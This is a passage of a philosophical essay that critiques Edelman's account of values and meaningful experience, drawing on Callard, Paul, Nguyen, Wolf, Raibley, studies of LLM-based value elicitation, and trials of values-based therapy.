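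Accepting a card also doesn't show that a person lives by it. Edelman's own method requires recent occasions and an account of what the policy crowded out, which a short chat about an imaginary user's question may not provide. The cards describe what *ChatGPT* should do, not how participants live, so a parent could sincerely want it to be patient with troubled teenagers yet be impatient with their own. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation.

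A stronger test would use the card to predict what people do. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) proposes something like this for privacy. Participants play a role-playing game full of moral dilemmas, a language model helps write a moral profile of each player, and the players then make decisions in new scenarios. The researchers judge the profile by how well it predicts those decisions. This would still only test choices in a game, but a card that predicted nothing would be hard to defend.

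The links between values also have weaknesses. The 500 participants read three stories each, so they made at most 1,500 judgements, an average of no more than 15 per link. More importantly, GPT-4 designed the stories to make each change look like progress. A reader who agrees that the parent became wiser may be responding to the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. The obvious experiment is to give half the readers the reverse story, in which a parent who had relied on curiosity discovers the importance of discipline. If most of them also said that this parent had become wiser, the link would mean very little.

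The finding that 89% of people thought their value had a fair place is also less clear than it looks, because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, they say they showed people their own value between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether the position was fair. In an appendix, they say people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. These descriptions aren't equivalent, since people often think a vote was fair without agreeing with the outcome.

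People chose cards written for their own question about as often as cards written for the other two questions (38.2% and 38.3% of the times they saw them). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. But if a card about abortion advice suits a question about rioters' weapons just as well, it may not be very specific.

The participants were all American, and they judged the process rather than its results. *OpenAI x DFT* predicts that satisfaction will fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. There appears to be no independent replication. A new trial could use far better models than GPT-4. These would probably conduct better interviews but also write more persuasive stories.

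### Values that people grasp by living by them

Even an accurate card might fail to convey the value. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music, though she can't yet hear what is so good about it. She could say that she is taking the class for the credit, which isn't her real reason, or that great music is worth knowing, which she realises she only half understands. Callard calls her reason "proleptic" because it depends on a value that she grasps poorly now and hopes to grasp better later. Only someone who has come to love the music can fully see why the class was worth taking.

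In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful but no human could understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches parents something they could not have learned in any other way and may also change what they care about. People therefore can't decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like and judging how good that would be.

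Callard holds that newcomers don't fully understand why something is good, and Paul holds that they don't know what it would be like. On either view, a childless reader would miss something important even if a mother wrote an excellent card about watching her child discover things.

The best reply to Callard is that stating a value is different from getting someone to appreciate it, and that the same is true of goals. A stamp collector can tell her nephew exactly which stamp she wants, and he can find it without knowing why she wants it. Similarly, the student's teacher can tell her to listen for when the opening tune returns in the cellos, and she can do so before she understands why it matters. A values card contains this sort of instruction, so it may be just what someone in the student's position needs.

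Edelman accepts much of what Callard says. Values-Based Data Science & Design argues that someone who has only heard about a way of living can't notice its scattered benefits, and has to try it first. It adds that when people do keep others from repeating their mistakes, they often do so through stories or simulations rather than explanations.

The reply to Callard is weaker for values that require a trained eye or ear. The nephew needs only a catalogue to recognise the stamp, but a beginner who reads "crispy licks" on a guitarist's card may not recognise one when he hears it. He can't follow the instruction until he has learned part of the skill. Some goals also require this training, such as a potter's goal of getting a certain glaze exactly right, but they are less common.

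Paul's own example of having a child suggests a reply. "To have a child before I am thirty-five" is a clear goal, although the person who has it doesn't know what reaching it will be like. If this ignorance doesn't make the goal unclear, it doesn't make a value unclear either. It does make it hard for people to judge how much a value would mean to them. They can often find out with little effort, as the cyclist did by noticing the wind for one afternoon. But people can't briefly try out being a parent, and some of the values that matter most to them depend on experiences like this. One of Edelman's examples is a mother's value of "letting her child get bumped around a bit".

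Klingefjord and colleagues are more optimistic about outsiders. They say that participants could "endorse and evaluate moral reasoning without having lived through it themselves". Their best evidence concerns abortion. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them (about 13). The researchers ranked values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages that gives more weight to links from highly ranked items. Informed Autonomy rose towards the top as they counted more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes.

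This may mean that people without the experience recognised the wisdom of those who had it. But autonomy is a familiar American ideal, so they could have voted for it without learning anything. A better test of Callard's and Paul's doubts would use a value that only experienced people hold and that others find odd at first.

### Values that shrink when people publish them

C. Thi Nguyen worries about what happens after people have successfully stated a value, a problem Nguyen calls value capture. A person begins with rich and subtle values, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets that version take over their reasoning. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps, even when a swim would do them more good. Someone joins a social network to talk to people and ends up writing whatever gets the most likes.

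Nguyen also discusses American law schools, drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before magazines ranked the schools, applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because the schools described themselves in different ways. Once there was a single ranking, many applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them, without having to work out what they wanted from a legal education.

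According to Nguyen, this can happen even when institutions are careful, because information has to pass between people who know little about each other, and it is easier to share without the details that only insiders understand. A statement of a value that works for everyone is therefore likely to be cruder than the value was for the person who first held it.

Values cards are much richer than a step count, but they have some of the same problems. The "Religious Adherence" card was already missing its holder's main condition by the end of the interview. Merging similar cards also replaces some people's own wording with a standard version. *OpenAI x DFT* proposes using the lists on the cards as criteria for scoring an AI model's replies. If an employer scored employees in the same way, the employees would have a reason to satisfy the card even if it no longer described anything they cared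 about.

Edelman and colleagues share much of Nguyen's concern. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for the platform, then the number of advertisements seen, and finally quarterly revenue. They think a more detailed format would preserve more of the original wish as it passes from one institution to the next. But if Nguyen is right about why simple measures spread, institutions will be tempted to simplify the detailed format too.

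The best reply to Nguyen is that leaving values unstated doesn't protect them from capture. Suppose a hospital says that it values "care" and measures this by whether nurses record a pain score every four hours. A nurse who used to watch her patients' faces may start to focus on recording the scores on time. If the nurses have written down that they look for patients who go quiet or stop reaching for their water, she can show that the score omits these signs. She would find it harder to explain what the score omits if she could appeal only to the word "care".

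But the card helps her only if the hospital is willing to weigh it against the score. If the managers have merely read it, they can agree that it is a fine description and still go by the score. If they and the nurses have jointly committed themselves to it in Gilbert's sense, she has the standing to tell them when they are breaking that commitment. She would also need to be able to revise the card when she learns to notice something new, or the nurses may look only for what is already on it.

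## Meaningful experience as living by one's sources of meaning

Edelman thinks a shift feels meaningful to the nurses because they look for the things on their card. The card doesn't show this, even if it describes exactly what they look for in their patients. In an early draft in Values-Based Data Science & Design, he concludes that people experience meaning when they live by their sources of meaning or adopt new ones. More exactly, a moment is meaningful when a person's attention is guided by something they judge to be part of living well, and meaningless when it is guided only by means to other things.

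One of his examples is shopping for breakfast. He checks prices because money is short this month, and how filling each item is because he works better on a full stomach. He also thinks about how his body will feel after eating, and whether the taste might briefly lift him out of his morning routine. He wouldn't think his life diminished if he never looked at a price again, but he would if he stopped noticing how food tastes. So the trip is meaningful if he chooses mostly by taste and bodily feeling, and meaningless if worry about money crowds them out.

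The idea has some appeal. Someone who skis a difficult slope while thinking about house prices will probably not find the run very meaningful, even if she makes the same turns as a more attentive skier.

The thesis is that a moment is meaningful when, and only when, one attends to something one judges part of living well. Edelman sometimes goes further and identifies the feeling of meaning with the sense of being in touch with what one has judged part of a good life. But in a footnote in Values-Based Data Science & Design, he says that people would mostly try to live by their values even without a feeling of meaning, though they would find it harder to tell when they were succeeding. That makes the feeling a signal that one is living by one's values, and like hunger, it can be missing or false.

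A meaningful moment is also different from a meaningful life. A doctor who runs a vaccination campaign may spend most of her days on invoices and fridge temperatures, feel little as she works, and still have an unusually meaningful life. A man who thinks his life is pointless may have a meaningful half hour playing the piano for his aunt. Edelman's thesis is about moments and how they feel, so it would take a further argument to show that a life is meaningful in proportion to the number of such moments in it.

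### Andrew and Janet

Andrew denounces lies because he believes dishonesty is undermining democracy. He looks like a counterexample because he would say that promoting honesty is meaningful, even though honesty is at first a social vision for him and not a source of meaning. Edelman agrees that it is meaningful, but thinks the meaning comes from a policy Andrew already had, of "taking action, grappling with the biggest problem he sees in the world".

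Edelman suggests two questions to check whether Andrew finds meaning in promoting honesty or in grappling with a great problem. Has Andrew ever promoted honesty without feeling that he was tackling a great problem, and was that less meaningful? Has he ever tackled a great problem without involving honesty, say by going to the library to work out what to do next, and was that still meaningful? If Andrew answers yes to both, the meaning probably comes from the grappling. Edelman describes his own work in the same way. He wants to spread the ability to put values into words, but doing so doesn't always feel meaningful to him. He attributes the meaning to a policy of responding as deeply as he can to the world's situation.

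The questions help separate Andrew's cause from his way of pursuing it, though the two usually go together. He has the same cause on the morning he confronts a lying councillor and the afternoon he corrects an address list, so if only the morning felt meaningful, the cause alone can't explain why. But it may still be part of the explanation. Suppose Andrew learns that the lies he spent a year exposing were harmless and that democracy was never in danger. He would probably feel that the year had lost some of its meaning, although he had grappled as hard as ever. Edelman could reply that he claims only that the year felt meaningful at the time. Even so, Andrew could follow the policy only because he believed the problem was real and serious, so what he hoped to bring about was part of what he was attending to.

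Janet's case shows the difference between a meaningful choice and meaningful work. She feared crushing guilt, and even losing her children, if she turned down the job at Soulcrushingjobs.com. If the few options she considered suggest that need guided her search, Edelman concludes that she prefers a better situation, in which she could choose by her values, to this job.

A short list of options is weak evidence of what guided Janet's choice, though. In a town with one employer, a mother guided by responsibility and a mother guided by fear would both find only one job. Feeding her children also seems to be part of being a responsible parent, not only a means to it, just as holding back from shouting is part of being civil. By Edelman's own distinction between means and parts, Janet's choice may express her values even if fear also drove it.

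Janet's job is still soul-crushing. At work she may attend only to her quota and her supervisor's mood, and Edelman would rightly expect those hours to feel meaningless. Yet taking the job could be one of the most meaningful choices she has made. The difference matters because Edelman proposes that welfare calculations, recommender systems and methods of collective choice should count only meaningful choices. He wants to stop rewarding companies for pressuring people. But people as poor as Janet make more of their choices under pressure than others do, so the proposal could give their choices the least weight. Edelman does suggest asking people who have made such a choice whether they wish their situation had been different.

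### Brenda and Carla

In one of Edelman's examples, Brenda is drinking her morning tea and watching a bird at the feeder when she suddenly sees it as her partner in a great project. She feels that they are both exploring what it is like to be alive. She finds this profoundly meaningful and thinks it is a right way to live, but she has no idea how to repeat it. She therefore has no attentional policy, yet the moment is as meaningful as any in the other examples.

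Edelman first responds that he loses little by leaving such moments out, since people learn over time to live out what began as a fleeting experience. That may be enough for a researcher compiling a list of values, but it doesn't explain why the moment was meaningful when it happened. His clause about adopting new sources of meaning comes closer to explaining this. In his footnotes, he calls moments like Brenda's "inspiration" and counts them among the ways people acquire policies. But Brenda hasn't adopted anything yet, and may never.

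He could give up the policy and keep the judgement, since Brenda does judge, while she watches the bird, that seeing it this way is part of living well. But the order differs from the supermarket case, where Edelman's judgement about taste came first, perhaps years earlier, and guided his attention. Brenda was already watching the bird when something shifted, and her judgement followed. She may have made it *because* the experience felt meaningful, in which case the experience's meaning can't consist in her acting on the judgement.

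Carla's case is the reverse. Her openness with friends is automatic, and Edelman doubts that she finds it meaningful. It might become meaningful later if she changed friends and had to work at it. In his June 2021 draft, Edelman turned this into a general account, with the example of Brenda. Her new way of seeing is at first meaningful. Once she has a policy of greeting the world as an explorer, it is both meaningful and wise. When the policy no longer needs her attention, it is still wise but no longer meaningful, though it may become so again if she gets too busy with work or loses touch with her curiosity. He calls meaning "the first derivative of a wise, good life", meaning its rate of change. Taken literally, this implies that someone who already lived as well as possible, and kept it up, would find nothing meaningful.

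Habit dulls some things, but a violinist who no longer has to watch her fingers may find playing more meaningful than she did as a beginner, because she can listen to the music. Carla, too, may have stopped attending to her own openness and started attending to her friend. Edelman could say that she is then living by a different policy, and perhaps she is. That explanation is harder to apply to a couple married for forty years, who may take each other's hands without thinking and yet, if asked, call it one of the most meaningful things in their lives. They would probably be talking about the marriage, not about how any one evening felt. Carla's openness may give meaning to her life in the same way, even though she hardly ever notices it.

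### Grief and good news

Grief is hard to fit into a theory built on choices, because a grieving person often isn't choosing anything. Suppose a woman is sorting her dead father's tools. She wants to give his apprentice the ones he used most, so she looks for worn handles, and she thinks of this care as part of being his daughter. Edelman's account fits this well. But when she wakes at three that night, overwhelmed by his absence, no policy is directing her attention to him. Some people would call that hour meaningless, and others would call it one of the most meaningful of the year because it shows how much he mattered to her.

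"Meaningful" may only mean "momentous" here, and Edelman doesn't have to explain why deaths are momentous. But if he asks people to recall meaningful times, some will describe funerals, and he needs a way to tell which sense of the word they have in mind.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) describes a milder case, in which a woman spends a depressing hour in a drab hospital room with her brother, who is irritable and in pain. She goes because she loves him, not for her own benefit or out of a sense of duty. Wolf thinks that openness to such reasons is at the core of our ability to live meaningful lives. Edelman could describe the visit as a practice of looking for what the brother needs. That may be accurate, but she visits for her brother's sake, not because attentive visiting belongs in a good life.

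Suppose a hospital rings a father to say that his son's leukaemia is in remission. He wasn't looking for anything in particular, and it was the doctors who treated his son. He got the outcome he wanted most, and it would be strange to tell him that the moment was pleasant but not meaningful. The employee who got a raise, by contrast, may be delighted with her 55,000 without finding it meaningful. Both got what they wanted, and the difference between them is how much the outcome matters, not what either was attending to.

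When someone seems to find goals meaningful, Edelman advises checking for a policy such as aiming high or being diligent. This might explain a climber's joy at the summit, but not the father's, which would be just as great if he had never been diligent. Edelman could say instead that the father is glad because he can go on being a father in the ways he values. That is surely part of it, but he would be glad even if his son were about to emigrate and he expected to see little of him.

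### Is there always a hidden policy?

Edelman can look for a policy behind every apparent exception. He does this even with readers inspired by his own vision of a meaning-based economy. In his view, they find meaning in a policy of theirs that the vision can help with, perhaps "working towards a better world", rather than in the vision itself. A description that broad fits almost anyone who cares about anything. If an interviewer can always find such a policy, no case could count against the thesis.

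Edelman's way of collecting sources of meaning adds to the problem. He asks people to recall a meaningful time, list what they were attending to, and keep the items that felt meaningful. He similarly said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that we have to find a choice that would feel meaningful to the person in order to establish a difference in sources of meaning. But if he uses the feeling of meaning to identify the sources, we learn nothing new by finding them in meaningful moments.

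Critics can still test Edelman's thesis. Andrew could answer no to both questions. And the tests for telling a source of meaning from a means, such as offering the person a clone, don't rely on the feeling of meaning, so a researcher could use them to list someone's policies and then, a week later, ask which moments of that week had felt meaningful. Edelman proposes something close to this. He would collect meaningful and meaningless times, note which policies the person could and couldn't follow in each, and compare policies with other possible explanations, including goals and social visions. The comparison would be a real test as long as the interviewer added no policies after hearing which moments were meaningful. A meaningful moment, such as getting good news from a hospital, would then count against the thesis if no policy on the list covered it.

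### Absorbed in something worthless

Wolf imagines a man who lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace*. If he gives each letter his full attention and judges this to be part of living well, then by Edelman's account the time he spends copying is meaningful. Wolf denies that copying makes his life meaningful, however fulfilling he finds it.

In Wolf's view, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", which requires a person to love something that deserves their love and to engage with it actively. She argues for this with the case of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and injected him with a substance that made him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this would make his existence a good one. Wolf thinks something is still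 missing, because nothing ever comes of his efforts. She can make sense of his fulfilment only if he is deluded and sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or if the drug has dulled his mind so much that he can't tell how futile it is.

Doing something worthwhile isn't enough either if you don't love it. Suppose Sisyphus's rolling stone scared off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community, but he neither knew nor cared. Wolf sees no reason to call his existence more meaningful because of this. She thinks love and worth have to fit together, and that finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as worthwhile.

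Two commentators in the same volume doubt that Wolf needs the condition about worth. Nomy Arpaly argues that no normal adult would be fulfilled by a life spent gazing at a goldfish, so human psychology already excludes the troublesome cases. Jonathan Haidt worries that a standard of objective value could wrongly exclude activities that people engage in deeply, such as breeding horses. Wolf answers that it is good if such standards make horse breeders and analytic philosophers ask whether what they do deserves so much attention. Arpaly may be right that hardly anyone is like the copyist, but if someone were, she would have to say that his life was as meaningful as a good doctor's or find some other fault with it.

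Another commentator, Robert Adams, argues that a magnificent failure can make a life highly meaningful, and gives the example of the man behind the failed plot to kill Hitler. This supports Edelman to some extent, since the man never achieved the outcome he wanted. But the plot's purpose matters. If he had spent the same courage and care on murdering a rival for a promotion, few people would admire the meaning in it.

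Edelman and Wolf needn't disagree about the copyist, because Edelman is describing how the man's afternoons feel and Wolf is assessing his life. Edelman accepts that people can be wrong about what belongs in a good life, and he defines wisdom as knowing from experience which policies are broadly beneficial. If copying does the man no good beyond the copying itself, his policy is unwise. The policy would still guide his attention and his afternoons would still feel meaningful, so the feeling doesn't prove that he is spending them well. A gambler at a slot machine may be just as absorbed, but he probably doesn't think of gambling as part of living well, so Edelman can call his hours absorbing but not meaningful.

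Wolf and Edelman do seem to disagree about whether sensory pleasure can be meaningful. Wolf says that even an intense pleasure, such as eating a perfectly ripe peach, isn't naturally described as fulfilling, whereas Edelman counts being carried away by a taste as one of his sources of meaning. They may disagree because Wolf thinks people want their lives to have value from some point of view other than their own. That would also explain why Andrew would be upset to learn that democracy had been safe all along, but Edelman couldn't make a similar discovery about a taste he had enjoyed.

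### Realising one's values

Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) discusses a theory on which it is good for people to realise their values, knowingly and through their own activity, and bad for them to fail. How good or bad depends on how important the value is to them. The theory concerns welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it, which Raibley distinguishes from meaning. But he finds it plausible that people necessarily find some meaning, at least subjectively, in realising their values. He counts goals, relationships and principles as values, so a historian who finishes her book would be realising a value even without any policy of attention.

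The father in the car park is a harder case for this theory. Raibley considers a man who wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop but does nothing about it. If the cutting stops, he has not realised a value, because he played no part. If he had raised money for charities that helped, he would have benefited to some degree. A father who could only wait would be like the man who did nothing, yet it is hard to believe that the best phone call of his life did not benefit him directly.

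Several objections that Raibley considers also bear on Edelman's thesis. The philosopher Daniel Haybron gives the example of Claudia, a lawyer who values wealth and status above happiness. She has plenty of both but is anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy teaching or painting, but she wouldn't switch. If welfare consists in realising one's values, Claudia seems to be doing well. Edelman can avoid this result, because wealth and status are outcomes and she may spend her days attending only to means. He would expect those days to feel empty. But if she also judged that driving a hard bargain was part of living well, he would have to expect her to find her work meaningful and be miserable in it. That isn't absurd, since Wolf points out that the things that grip us often bring stress and disappointment.

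The philosopher Christine Korsgaard describes someone who wants a piece of cake, steps back from the desire, decides against eating it and walks away from the fridge "feeling a sense of dignity". Arpaly replies that this could be the inner monologue of a woman with severe anorexia. Such a woman may attend closely to her hunger, approve of resisting it, and regard the resistance as part of who she is. Edelman's thesis implies that her moment at the fridge is meaningful, and it may well feel that way to her. If so, he is right about the feeling, but it would be dangerous to treat it as evidence of what is good for her.

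Raibley's solution is to ask how well people function as agents. They should realise their values and have the health and good spirits to keep doing so. Their values should be possible to realise together, change in response to experience, and not conflict with drives and emotions they can't easily alter. By this standard, the woman is worse off even when she resists the cake, and Claudia should treat her misery as evidence about her values. The revised theory is more plausible, but it no longer relies on values alone. To identify experiences that are good for people, and not just ones that feel meaningful, Edelman would probably have to amend his thesis in a similar way.

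Meaning and welfare can also conflict when nothing is wrong with the person's values. Raibley imagines a 29-year-old dissident who joins a public protest knowing that she will be imprisoned for years as a result. It might be the most meaningful thing she ever does, but she might lose her health and her friends because of it.

### What psychologists measure

Psychologists use "sources of meaning" much more broadly than Edelman does. Tatjana Schnell's questionnaire covers 26 of them, including religion, achievement, power, community, fun, unity with nature, and generativity (doing things of lasting value for others). These are areas of life, about as broad as the headings in Schwartz's surveys. Someone who loves working through hard problems and someone who loves winning might get the same high score for achievement, but only the first clearly has a source of meaning in Edelman's sense.

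Schnell also uses separate measures for the sense that life is meaningful and for crises of meaning, in which people suffer because their lives seem empty. She has found many people who have neither. Edelman's contrast between meaningful and meaningless moments leaves out this middle ground. Someone who wipes their glasses to see better is attending only to a means, but few people would say that the moment felt meaningless.

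Other psychologists, including Frank Martela and Michael Steger, divide the feeling that life is meaningful into coherence (one's life makes sense), purpose (one has aims that give it direction), and significance (it is worth living). Edelman's account is closest to significance. Brenda's moment with the bird also has coherence, because she suddenly sees how the two of them belong together. The death of a parent may take coherence away.

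Purpose is a problem for Edelman's thesis. Andrew has plenty of purpose because he is trying to bring something about. If purpose is one part of felt meaning, then having goals contributes to meaning even without policies of attention. Edelman could answer that the three parts of felt meaning describe how people feel about their lives, whereas his thesis is about moments. But then research on meaning in life can't do much to support his thesis either.

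### Studies of acting on one's values

Researchers have studied whether acting on one's values goes with feeling well more often than whether it goes with finding life meaningful. Criddle and colleagues summarise several studies that followed people from day to day. In one, how far people acted on their values on a given day predicted their well-being and distress better than how far they did so on average. People whose valued actions varied more from day to day also became more distressed over time. This suggests that what someone does on a given day matters, not only what sort of person they generally are. But people may also find it easier to act on their values on days when they already feel well.

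Trials can do more to separate causes from effects. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Effects and Mechanisms of a Web- and Mobile-Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, randomly assigned 145 Chinese nurses with symptoms of anxiety or depression to a five-week online course in acceptance and commitment therapy or to a waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, the course reduced anxiety by 0.67 standard deviations and depression by 0.58, and the benefits were still there three months later. Changes in how far the nurses lived by their values helped to explain the improvement statistically, as did changes in their psychological flexibility and in their ability to distance themselves from their thoughts.

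However, these changes may not have caused the improvement. Lu and colleagues measured both the changes and the symptoms at the beginning and end of the course, so the nurses may have started living by their values because they felt less anxious. Feeling less anxious also does not necessarily mean experiencing more meaning. The questionnaire covered progress and obstacles in living by one's values, not what those values were.

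A Canadian trial that appeared in 2026 came closer to the question, because it measured fulfilment. The researchers randomly assigned 137 university students to a waiting list or to Korsa, a course of five weekly group sessions based on the same therapy. In one exercise, students imagined their eightieth birthday party and what their family and friends would say about them. To measure fulfilment, the researchers asked students how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel that I am living a full life". The students also rated the importance of "intrinsic" values, such as close relationships and personal growth, and "extrinsic" ones, such as wealth, fame and image. These were the average scores:

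| | Korsa, before | Korsa, after | Waiting list, before | Waiting list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life fulfilment (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 3.11 | 2.89 | 2.85 |
| Intrinsic values (1 to 7) | 6.19 | 6.29 | 6.05 | 6.09 |
| Extrinsic values (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.18 | 3.25 |

After the course, the Korsa students were significantly more fulfilled than those on the waiting list and cared significantly less about extrinsic values. The course had no significant effect on intrinsic values, perhaps because the students already rated them highly. The study found only limited evidence that the change in values caused the rise in fulfilment. The estimated effect through extrinsic values was small (0.05 in standardised units) and not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and there was no detectable effect through intrinsic values.

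The trial has other weaknesses. Thirty-five per cent of the Korsa group did not complete the second questionnaire, compared with 11 per cent of the waiting list, and students who went to more sessions did not improve more. The fulfilment scale also includes the statement "nothing can stop me from doing something that's important to me", so a course that encourages people to do what is important to them may raise the score almost by definition.

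The way the researchers measured values is a bigger problem for Edelman's thesis. They told students that everyone has long-term goals or aspirations, then asked how important each goal on a list was to them, including having good friends and having expensive possessions. The trial therefore compared two kinds of goal, so it can't show whether living by values gives people something that achieving goals does not.

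None of these studies compares values with goals directly, and no published study appears to do so for felt meaning. The student goal-setting trials added a values exercise to a lesson on goals and looked at outcomes such as grades. Criddle and colleagues also describe an experiment at a university cycling class, in which people's heart rates were higher when they saw a personal statement of why they exercised than an instruction such as "push through your heels". They relate this to valuing, but one of the statements was "to fit into my skinny jeans", which is a goal that anyone can check has been met.

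A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could list each person's sources of meaning and goals, then message them several times a day for two weeks to ask what they had been attending to, whether they had got closer to a goal, and how meaningful the last half hour had felt. The informative moments would be those when someone attended to a source of meaning without getting closer to a goal, or got closer to a goal without attending to a source of meaning. For example, a woman who considers listening well part of being a good colleague might listen well through a meeting that achieves nothing, then win a contract the next day while thinking about her bonus. If Edelman is right, she should find the meeting more meaningful than winning the contract.
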